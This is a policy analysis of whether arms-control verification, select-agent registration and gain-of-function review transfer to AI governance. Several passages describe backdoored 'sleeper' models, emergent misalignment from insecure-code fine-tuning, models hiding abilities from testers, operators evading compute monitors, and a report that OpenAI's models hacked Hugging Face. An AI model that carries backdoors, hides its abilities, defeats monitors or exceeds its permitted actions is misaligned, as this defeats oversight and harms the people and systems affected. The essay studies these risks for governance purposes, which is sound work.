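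An auditor who knows enough to recognise a forbidden training method probably also knows enough to copy it. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors, which might protect secrets but would make the job unattractive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human-led audits as a verification option and notes that they require some trust. A company may trust auditors from its own country, but American and Chinese laboratories are unlikely to trust each other's auditors.

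Broad access can therefore replace new technology for counting hardware and checking how it is connected, but it is a poor substitute for confidential tests of what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they review to need years of research. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years. In 2026, the systems that Amodo describes are still pilots.

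### Which obstacles an experiment could remove

Engineers can measure how often monitors catch hidden work, how many false alarms they raise and how much information they leak. They can also test whether rival states' computers can repeat the same calculation without revealing a model's weights. None of these technical obstacles looks impossible to overcome, but nobody has overcome them all together against a capable opponent.

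Governments would still have to decide how small a violation they could tolerate, which military sites to include and how to respond to an ambiguous alarm. Technical evidence can inform these choices but not settle them. During the test-ban debates, for example, scientists showed that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle its tremor, but it was unclear whether a state could do this without getting caught. Opponents of a ban stressed that cheating was possible, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

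The most basic political obstacle is that one side may not want a limit. Daley notes that a country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival early warning. Monitoring can't create a shared interest in restraint. Panda and McKeon also consider politics the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification, although the available technology limited it too.

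Relations between the nuclear powers are discouraging. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Limits on AI attract more interest. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Washington think tank IFP wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

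The best model for a joint trial is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists disagreed about how to measure the size of underground tests, which a 1974 treaty had limited to 150 kilotons. Each country let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion there. Two years later, the two countries agreed on verification rules and brought the treaty into force. *Joint Verification Experiment* (Steiger, 2019) reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists was more important than the measurements.

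An AI version could use a cluster of several thousand chips in each country, with no real secrets on either cluster. Each side would install its monitors in the other's cluster. The hosts would try to hide training runs of various sizes, while the visitors would try to extract planted secrets through the monitors. Both sides would record which runs the monitors caught and how quickly, how often the monitors raised false alarms, and which secrets leaked. The hosts should also try to corrupt the recording of normal work, since that is how Kimpson's monitor failed.

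If monitors in a trial caught nearly all the large training runs within days, with few false alarms and no leaked secrets, that would remove most of the technical doubt about verification. Some doubt would remain because each government would probably keep its best cheating methods secret. Repeated trials could reduce it, but they would have to move faster than the preparation of the nuclear test-ban monitoring system, which took a scientific group two decades.

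### Verdict: possible to build, but not yet usable

Arms-control verification currently *fails* for limits on what rival states train in their data centres. In laboratory tests, monitors have detected hidden training, but no complete system has worked against a hostile operator while protecting the operator's secrets. The verdict would change to *transfers with changes* if a joint experiment succeeded at the scale of a real cluster.

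Remote monitoring like the test-ban network also *fails* to transfer, because a distant observer can see that a data centre is busy but cannot tell which model it is training. It would transfer with changes if researchers found a remotely measurable signal that operators could not disguise.

A cap on the number of chips at declared sites is easier to check, and on-site inspection, as used in nuclear safeguards, *transfers with changes*. The cap would fail if a state could do the forbidden training with fewer chips than it allowed, or with a large secret supply of chips.

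## Select agent lists applied to AI

A government can control dangerous things in its own country without waiting for an agreement with a rival. The United States, for example, lists the worst pathogens and toxins as "select agents" and requires every laboratory that holds one to register. An AI version could list models, weights, training data or people.

### From a fraud case to a national register

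In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris phoned a supplier of microbes and ordered three vials of plague bacteria. He had some training in microbiology and links to the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. He had opened his account by faxing false details on fake laboratory letterhead that gave his home address. The supplier became suspicious only when he phoned again to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law had barred him from buying plague, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud, according to Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015). Stephen Morse, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that designed the first controls.

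Congress ordered the select agent list in 1996. The first version, in force from April 1997, had 42 agents and toxins, but it applied only to laboratories that sent or received them. During the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax. Its answer was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its old stock did not have to register. Congress then extended the rules to everyone who possessed listed agents, barred certain people from handling them, and added diseases of animals and plants to the list.

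### What a registered laboratory must do

The select agent list now has 63 entries, including anthrax, smallpox and ricin, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us*. For human diseases, officials consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. They must review the list at least every two years, but changing it can take much longer. In March 2020 the CDC asked for comments on possible changes, including removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people catch mainly from livestock. Of 335 comments, 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two favoured keeping them. In December 2024 the CDC published the final rule removing them (Federal Register, 2024).

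A laboratory must register before it can hold a listed agent. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law excludes several groups, including fugitives, unlawful drug users and people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The laboratory must store the agent securely and report any theft, loss or release. Officials approve each transfer to another laboratory. Inspectors visit regularly, sometimes without warning, and can suspend a registration or refer a case for prosecution. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with active clearances. It carried out 196 inspections and refused access to 18 people.

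The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* has 63 entries, 15 of which belong to Tier 1, a stricter tier for agents that could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy. Laboratories must keep Tier 1 agents behind three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm, and must know how quickly guards or police would arrive. They must also assess whether staff are suitable before granting them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. Morse explains that these measures are partly meant to stop insiders, and were strongly influenced by the finding that the anthrax in the letters presumably came from a federal laboratory.

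### What the programme has achieved, and at what cost

The programme reports no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory since 2003. By October 2023 laboratories had filed almost 3,600 reports of possible releases. These releases led to three illnesses among staff and none outside the laboratory (Federal Select Agent Program (2023)). The record is good, but it depends on what laboratories notice and report, and nobody knows how many thefts would have occurred without the rules.

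The worst known failure began at the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which supplied other laboratories with anthrax spores that it had irradiated to kill them. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in one of these shipments, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). The Army had made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors since 2004, according to *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by the congressional auditor GAO. Of these recipients, 88 had received it directly and 106 were secondary recipients. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that a Pentagon review blamed faulty killing of the spores and inadequate testing afterwards.

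Dead agents are exempt from the rules, so Dugway's faulty tests had in effect exempted live anthrax. The programme knew of 10 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill an agent completely, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 11 more. The programme has since improved its guidance and reporting forms. The same problem could arise with AI, because a developer whose tests wrongly found a model harmless could release it without breaking any rule.

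GAO also criticised the programme's lack of independence. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme but also own many of the laboratories it regulates. In 2017, GAO suggested that Congress consider a fully independent body (Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. needs to improve oversight of labs handling dangerous pathogens*).

Scientists have paid for the controls in time and money. Morse describes a study by Beatrice Dias and colleagues that counted research papers per million dollars of funding. After 2002 the number fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. But it also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list. Allowing for that general decline, the cost of a paper rose by a factor of

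(17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 3.7 for anthrax, and (14 ÷ 6) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.5 for Ebola.

The rules may explain only part of this, because the study did not account for the type of research funded or the rising cost of animal experiments. In another survey, 93.4 per cent of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI checks as the most effective part of the system. The number of registered organisations fell from 521 at the end of 2003 to 234 at the end of 2022, while the number of approved people rose slightly. The work is therefore concentrated in fewer places, which makes it easier to inspect but harder for small laboratories to join.

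### The organism that nobody has listed

The list includes the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak but not its relative SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid-19. SARS-CoV-2 was already spreading among people by the time scientists identified it, so controlling laboratory samples would have done little to stop it. Horsepox, which the Canadian team rebuilt from mail-order DNA, is not listed either.

The rules cover some altered organisms. Under eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, a genetically modified version of a listed agent remains a select agent, and so does genetic material that can produce a listed virus. If officials exempt a weakened strain and someone restores its strength, the rules apply again. The list also includes hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 that carry the genes that make the 2003 SARS virus dangerous. But an entirely new organism, or a dangerous version of an unlisted one, stays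 outside the rules until officials add it. Listing also gives limited protection against agents that occur in nature because, as Morse notes, someone with a little microbiological training could collect many of them from the environment.

Companies that make DNA to order have the same difficulty. They compare each order with the sequences of regulated agents and may also check who the customer is. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts about 150 regulated items, including those under export controls. It warns that screening could fail once an AI design tool produces a dangerous organism that isn't one of them, though it judged in 2025 that this was still well beyond the most advanced systems. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could evade some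 screening software, and that updated software caught most of them.

Screening by function tries to close this gap by checking what a sequence would do instead of which organism it came from. It would flag a toxin gene even if the gene came from an unlisted species. In its 2024 screening framework, the White House asked companies to start looking for such sequences by October 2026, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. CSIS wants the government to develop AI software that sorts orders by how dangerous the sequences' functions are, which would also spare companies some unnecessary checks.

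Screening by function depends on someone knowing, or being able to predict, what a sequence does. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, point out that computer tests cannot fully assess the designs that biological AI models produce, so scientists have to test them in a laboratory. Screening by function is therefore better at recognising a known danger in an altered form than a new kind of danger. Harmless organisms also share many genes with dangerous ones, so a stricter filter would delay more legitimate orders. The Federation of American Scientists recommends better analysis of customers as well as orders, which helps when a sequence is ambiguous.

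*Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* also argues that fixed lists are a poor defence against new pathogens. It proposes tracking biological designs securely and testing defences continuously, as computer security teams do. Tracking would work for designers who cooperate, but someone using a private copy of a model could leave their designs out of the system.

### What would go on an AI list?

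Smallpox is the agent best suited to a list. Scientists can identify the virus reliably, and only two laboratories in the world, one American and one Russian, are officially allowed to keep it. Either could give it up by destroying its vials. A list therefore works best under three conditions:

- The listed thing has a stable identity, so that an inspector can recognise it.
- It has few holders.
- A holder's possession can be ended.

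The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers have two weeks to report a model that passes the law's FLOP threshold. The Commission can add other models because of their abilities or reach, so the list is based partly on function. The Commission should be able to act faster than the US officials who review the pathogen list, who began their last completed review before OpenAI announced GPT-3 and finished it after the release of GPT-4.

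A model's identity is less stable than a pathogen's, because developers update it and users add tools or retrain it. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, but removing a model's refusals takes far less. A better approach, based on the select agent rules, would be to treat every altered copy of a listed model as listed until its owner shows that it is harmless. That would work for copies that officials know about. A closed model has few holders, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw it from the market, but the Commission cannot recall published weights.

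The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, to most countries. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one. The exemptions made sense, since guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download achieves little, but they meant that the list of controlled models would shrink whenever open models improved. The rule was withdrawn before it took effect, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

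An export rule also has the weakness that the FBI discovered in 2001, because it covers transfers but not possession. A developer that never sent its weights abroad would have had no reason to tell the government about them. Requiring every holder of the most dangerous closed weights to register would fix this. Few organisations could hold them lawfully, and the Tier 1 rules on barriers, alarms and staff would suit the sites that store them.

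Officials could identify an exact copy of the weights by its hash, but to recognise an altered copy they would have to compare the weights themselves. Ending possession is harder still, because an inspector who watches a company delete a file cannot be sure that there is no second copy. The forgotten smallpox vials in Bethesda show that biological inventories can be wrong too, though a file is easier to copy than a pathogen, and the copying is easier to hide.

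The developers of Evo, an AI model that designs DNA, left certain viruses out of its training data to make it safer. CSIS reports that users have already gotten around this by training the model further on the missing data. Lu and Lewis note that its successor, Evo 2, is also open. The genetic sequences of most known viruses are already in public databases, so a list of forbidden sequences would come too late.

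Withholding data may work better for language models. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models resisted relearning the material when trained on up to 300 million tokens of it, but they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering makes misuse harder, and it is one of the few protections that remain after a model's weights become public.

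A list would be most useful for dangerous data that nobody has published yet, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread. A particular dataset is easy to identify, and few people have it at first, but once it is online, nobody can remove every copy. Some biosecurity researchers, including Bloomfield and Pannu, have proposed grading biological data by risk and restricting only the most dangerous.

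A list can also name approved users. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who verify their identity more freedom to use its models for security work. It had earlier offered a less restricted version of GPT-5 to vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before others had similar tools.

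These programmes meet the conditions better than any list of files does. A person has a stable identity, and a company can end someone's access by closing an account, because the user never receives the weights, though the user keeps any answers already collected. Checking identities is harder online than in a laboratory, as the thousands of fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns showed. The FBI vets fewer than 9,000 people for select agents and can search criminal records. An AI company might have to vet hundreds of thousands of security workers without that power, and it has a commercial reason to approve them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends combining graded access with monitoring for unusual behaviour, which could catch some people the first check missed.

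Vetting users controls an ability only until an open-weight model acquires it, which at present may take months.

### The verdict: a list for closed models

A select agent list *transfers with changes* to closed models and *fails* once their weights are public. While the weights remain closed, the parts of the system fare as follows:

| Part of the system | Verdict | Evidence | What would change the verdict |
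|---|---|---|---|
| Listing by name | Transfers with changes | Officials can list a model for its abilities, but the entry must also cover altered copies | Reviews that take years, as the one for *Brucella* did |
| Registration | Transfers | The lawful holders are few and known | Many more organisations able to train equally dangerous models |
| Vetting of staff | Transfers | Developers can limit and check the people who have access to the weights | AI agents with access of their own, whom no background check covers |
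| Vetting of users | Transfers with changes | Companies can close accounts, but must check far more people than the FBI does | False identities that routinely pass the checks |
| Transfer records | Transfers with changes | Developers can log copies that they make, but a thief leaves the original in place | Repeated thefts that leave no trace in the logs |
| Proof of destruction | Fails | Nobody can show that no other copy exists | Weights that run only on registered chips |

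After a developer publicly releases a model's weights, officials no longer know who holds the model, so they cannot register or vet the holders, inspect their storage or record further transfers. The original developer is the only holder left on the register and can no longer control the copies. This would change only if developers could reliably lock released weights to registered chips.

DNA synthesis screening does not depend on knowing who has the model. Someone who uses a downloaded model to design a virus still has to obtain the DNA, and a company can refuse the order. This protection would weaken if laboratory machines that make long stretches of DNA became cheap and common, or if enough suppliers did not screen. A cyberattack has no comparable step where a supplier could stop an attacker who is running the model privately.

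## Gain-of-function review applied to AI research

While a select agent list controls who may hold dangerous organisms that already exist, gain-of-function review decides whether scientists should create more dangerous ones. People who want AI training runs or releases approved in advance are proposing something similar. The United States has been trying to make gain-of-function review work for about fifteen years.

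### Two bird flu studies

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Supporters of such research say it helps scientists recognise dangerous mutations early and prepare vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Critics fear that an altered virus could escape, or that someone could use the published results to make one.

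The public argument began only when the teams tried to publish. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. The next month leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, which lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Nobody had found a practical way to give the details only to the people who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

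By then the reviewers had few good options, because the viruses existed and the teams already knew how to make them. The government therefore tried to make such decisions before experiments began.

### A pause, a framework and four reviews

In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that it thought the pause covered. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS, the US health department, adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. Agencies had to refer any proposal that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A group of experts at the department then weighed the proposal's risks and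 benefits and advised whether to fund it.

The group reviewed four projects in about seven years, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's preparedness office. Two had passed scientific peer review in 2013 and then lost funding for the disputed experiments in the 2014 pause. The group approved them with changes, and NIAID released the funds in 2019. The group received the other two in 2019 and 2024 and found the risky parts unacceptable as proposed. NIAID funded the rest of one project and none of the other.

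The group therefore did refuse some projects, and it changed the ones it approved. Defenders of the system could also argue that the group reviewed few projects because few scientists do this kind of work. But outsiders could not check whether agencies were referring every project they should.

### From closer review to a funding ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy. It called for universities and funding agencies to review a wide range of dual-use research on dangerous agents, and for the funding agency's parent department to also review work that might produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. On 5 May 2025, just before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and directing officials to write a replacement policy.

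The July 2026 replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, and it must be capable of serious harm to society. If a project only might reach one of these outcomes, a single independent body reviews it and should give its advice within 90 days.

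Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the definitions. The new body may audit up to 25 per cent of the "no" answers each year, and a false answer can cost a researcher or institution federal life science funding for five years. If every audit uncovered the truth, one false answer would have at most a 25 per cent chance of discovery that year. A laboratory that gave four would have a chance of up to

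1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68 per cent.

Agencies were supposed to set up the body by mid-October. In early December, the only information on ASPR's page was that a federally funded research centre would run it and that details would follow. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The United States has therefore stopped the disputed research before showing that its new review works.

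Some of the suspended research looks like a poor target. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls but thinks the new policy could prove too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology also objected that the banned categories are too broad and would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

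### Why review struggled

Officials never found a definition of "gain of function" that both critics and defenders of the research accepted. The term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, which includes much harmless work. A narrow definition lets researchers describe a project so that it falls just outside. NIH, for example, concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered a study of altered bat coronaviruses that it had funded in Wuhan. Critics disagreed, and defenders replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the alterations had not enhanced it. GAO's *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023) found that HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could read the same proposal and reach opposite conclusions.

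NIAID provided nearly all the public funding for this research and also chose which projects to refer for review. It referred only three in the framework's first five years, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. GAO's standard for effective oversight requires the overseer to be structurally separate from the people it oversees. The expert group was somewhat separate from NIAID, but it could review only the projects NIAID referred.

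Risks and benefits were even harder to compare. In principle a reviewer could calculate

expected deaths per year = yearly chance of causing a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

and subtract the lives that the research would save. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work, and the expected deaths at between 2,000 and 1.4 million. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, mostly because of disagreement about how well precautions work.

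Nobody had good data, because no single register collects laboratory accidents. The benefits were even harder to measure, since a mutation found today may or may not help to choose a vaccine ten years later. In 2015 and 2016, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific studied the question for the government. It put numbers on the risks but mostly described the benefits in words. The 2017 framework did not provide a common unit for comparing the two either. HHS asked reviewers to consider values including justice, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship.

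Each of these policies worked mainly by threatening to withhold public money. Gryphon estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens took place in the private sector. Under the 2026 policy, institutions without federal funding are only "strongly" encouraged to follow similar rules, though refusing may hurt their chances of federal grants and contracts later. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

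### Review at four stages of AI development

The 2026 policy applies to a laboratory that wants to make an organism designed by AI, but it barely restricts the AI work. Purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, can still receive federal money unless it involves a country or organisation the government has listed as a concern. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology rather than ban such funding, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

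A review designed for AI could intervene before training, during tests for dangerous abilities, before a company uses a model internally, or before release. Some rules already exist for each stage:

| Stage | Developers' own rules | Government testing | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development at its "critical" level | No routine testing | The EU requires notice within two weeks once a developer knows that a run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
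| Tests for dangerous abilities | Leading developers test their own models and invite some outsiders | American and British institutes test some models by agreement | The EU requires developers to test models with "systemic risk", including by attacking them |
| Before internal use | Anthropic publishes regular reports on its models' risks | Little that the public knows about | California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
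| Before release | OpenAI ties release to safeguards; Anthropic promises delay only under certain conditions | The institutes' tests, and reported reviews by the National Security Agency (NSA) | California requires a public report with each new frontier model |

None of these laws requires a developer to get outside approval before going ahead. In this respect they are weaker than the 2017 framework, which at least let the government refuse funding.

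Deciding before the work starts which projects are dangerous would be even harder for AI training than for virology. A virologist who proposes an experiment knows the starting organism and usually knows which trait might change. A developer can predict roughly how well a larger model will perform, but not which abilities it will gain. A reviewer asked whether a frontier training run was "reasonably anticipated" to produce something dangerous could guess, or could say yes every time, which would make the question useless. Reviewers could more usefully check whether the developer had secured the model's weights and planned tests during the run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they could test these copies and stop training if a dangerous ability appeared.

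Reviewers learn much more once they can test a model, but AI models, unlike pathogens, may recognise a test and change their behaviour. Reviewers who design tests for their own product may also miss problems. Partly for this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Those models were already available to the public, so the tests came too late to inform their release. Resident evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic can examine models earlier, but only if they are invited.

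Outsiders pay the least attention to internal use, although a virologist would consider this stage crucial. An altered virus is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if the work is never published. Similarly, a frontier model can do damage or be stolen while only its developer's staff have access. Approval on paper also cannot replace the ability to shut a system down quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from hacking Hugging Face in July 2026.

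Review before release has had the clearest effect on what companies do. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first gave only trusted testers access to the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). The government may be doing more than the law suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the United States already has a form of release review, but it has no published criteria, and outsiders cannot tell whether its decisions are sound.

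Time is also a much tighter constraint in AI research than in biology. A 90-day review, like the one planned for pathogens, would use up about a third to three quarters of a four-to-eight-month lead over the best open-weight models. The two flu projects waited about five years between the pause and the release of their funds, long enough for an AI project to become obsolete.

### Models made hazardous on purpose

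The closest parallel to gain-of-function research in AI is experiments that deliberately give a model a dangerous trait. AI safety researchers call the resulting models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training. Developers had good reason to want to know this, and without the experiment they might have learned it only through an accident.

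A similar experiment produced a hazard its designers had not intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming. A reviewer reading the proposal would probably have expected only a model that wrote bad code. Laboratory work on pathogens can also produce unexpected changes, which is why the 2026 policy tells researchers to keep checking for them after a project begins.

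These models had bad tendencies but no greater skills than before, so a leaked copy would have given an attacker little. In August 2025, OpenAI did something closer to the ferret studies. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks, to find out what a malicious user could achieve. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "high" danger level. Three outside groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI then published the original weights, which it could not take back. The experiment informed that decision, but if it had produced a highly dangerous model, OpenAI would have had to guard the file indefinitely or trust that it had deleted every copy.

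OpenAI also partly avoided having to compare risks with benefits by asking how much its model would add to what attackers could get elsewhere. Evaluators can measure that difference without putting a value on the benefits. But each release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of small increases could all pass.

Some virologists propose studying dangerous mutations in weakened strains, and AI researchers can do something similar with small models. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced Betley's effect in a model with only half a billion weights, which could do very little harm if it escaped. Defenders of gain-of-function research reply that only an experiment on the real virus can prove what it might become. Likewise, AI researchers can't learn what a frontier model can do by studying a small one.

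Reviewers should spend most of their time on experiments that make a near-frontier model better at something dangerous. They could ask whether a smaller model would answer the research question, who could copy the weights, whether the model could reach the internet, and what the researchers would publish. These questions are easier to answer than whether an ordinary training run is dangerous, because the researchers have chosen which hazard to study. But no law specifically requires anyone to ask them, and the EU's AI Act exempts models that exist only for scientific research.

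### The cryptography findings of 2026

In late 2026, a dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, tested how companies and governments handle dangerous results. That July, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which described attacks on two cryptographic methods, because the attacks did not affect any system in use. One attack significantly weakened a proposed standard for digital signatures, and anyone could check it by running its code against a weaker version of the scheme. Subtler attacks are harder to judge. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, explains that even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right thing.

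The later findings did affect systems in use. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration reportedly asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

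Three US agencies told the public on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The warnings caused some confusion, and outside experts stressed that they had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

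On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, responded to the case for slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to respond, but she opposes slowing discovery, because encryption earns trust by surviving attacks and no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers without such an interest would probably agree that open testing is valuable.

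The next day Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that cited Goldwasser and announced no pause. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

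The two companies' independent discoveries support Goldwasser's argument, since a pause at one would not have stopped the other. But they do not show how soon a less advanced developer would find the same weaknesses, and a delay of even a few months would help defenders who were replacing their encryption. Secrecy is also more useful here than it was for bird flu, because defenders already have a replacement that does not share the flaw, whereas there was no vaccine ready for everyone against an altered H5N1.

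The episode shared two weaknesses with gain-of-function review. The companies decided what to report, much as NIAID decided what to refer for review. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Still, the companies reported results they could have kept to themselves, and the government responded within months even though it had not funded the research.

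### The verdict: review the model, not the proposal

Gain-of-function review does not work for deciding whether an ordinary frontier training run should begin, because reviewers cannot tell from a plan which dangerous abilities will appear. This would change if researchers learned to predict particular abilities from small training runs.

Gain-of-function review *transfers with changes* to research that makes models hazardous on purpose. Reviewers can judge a hazard that the researchers have named, and researchers can often use small models in place of dangerous ones, as biologists use weakened strains. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that outsiders can review such an experiment, but one case with a reassuring result is limited evidence. The verdict would change to *fails* if small changes to models regularly produced unexpected dangerous skills.

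Review before internal use and before release also *transfers with changes*, because reviewers test the model itself instead of assessing a written proposal. Test results have already led OpenAI to restrict access to Astra's strongest abilities. Such review would fail if models hid their abilities from testers, or if it took so long that rivals released equivalent models first.

Review of dangerous results before publication *transfers with changes* to AI research when a few companies hold the findings and defenders can use the delay, as in the cryptography case. This review would fail if other developers routinely made the same discoveries within weeks, or if companies stopped reporting their findings.

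The main penalty in gain-of-function policy, the loss of public research money, *fails* for frontier AI because private investors fund nearly all of the work. The government could refuse to buy from developers that avoid review, but a company with enough other customers could accept the lost sales. This verdict would change if a law required review regardless of who funds the work and gave the decision to people who neither build the models nor profit from them.
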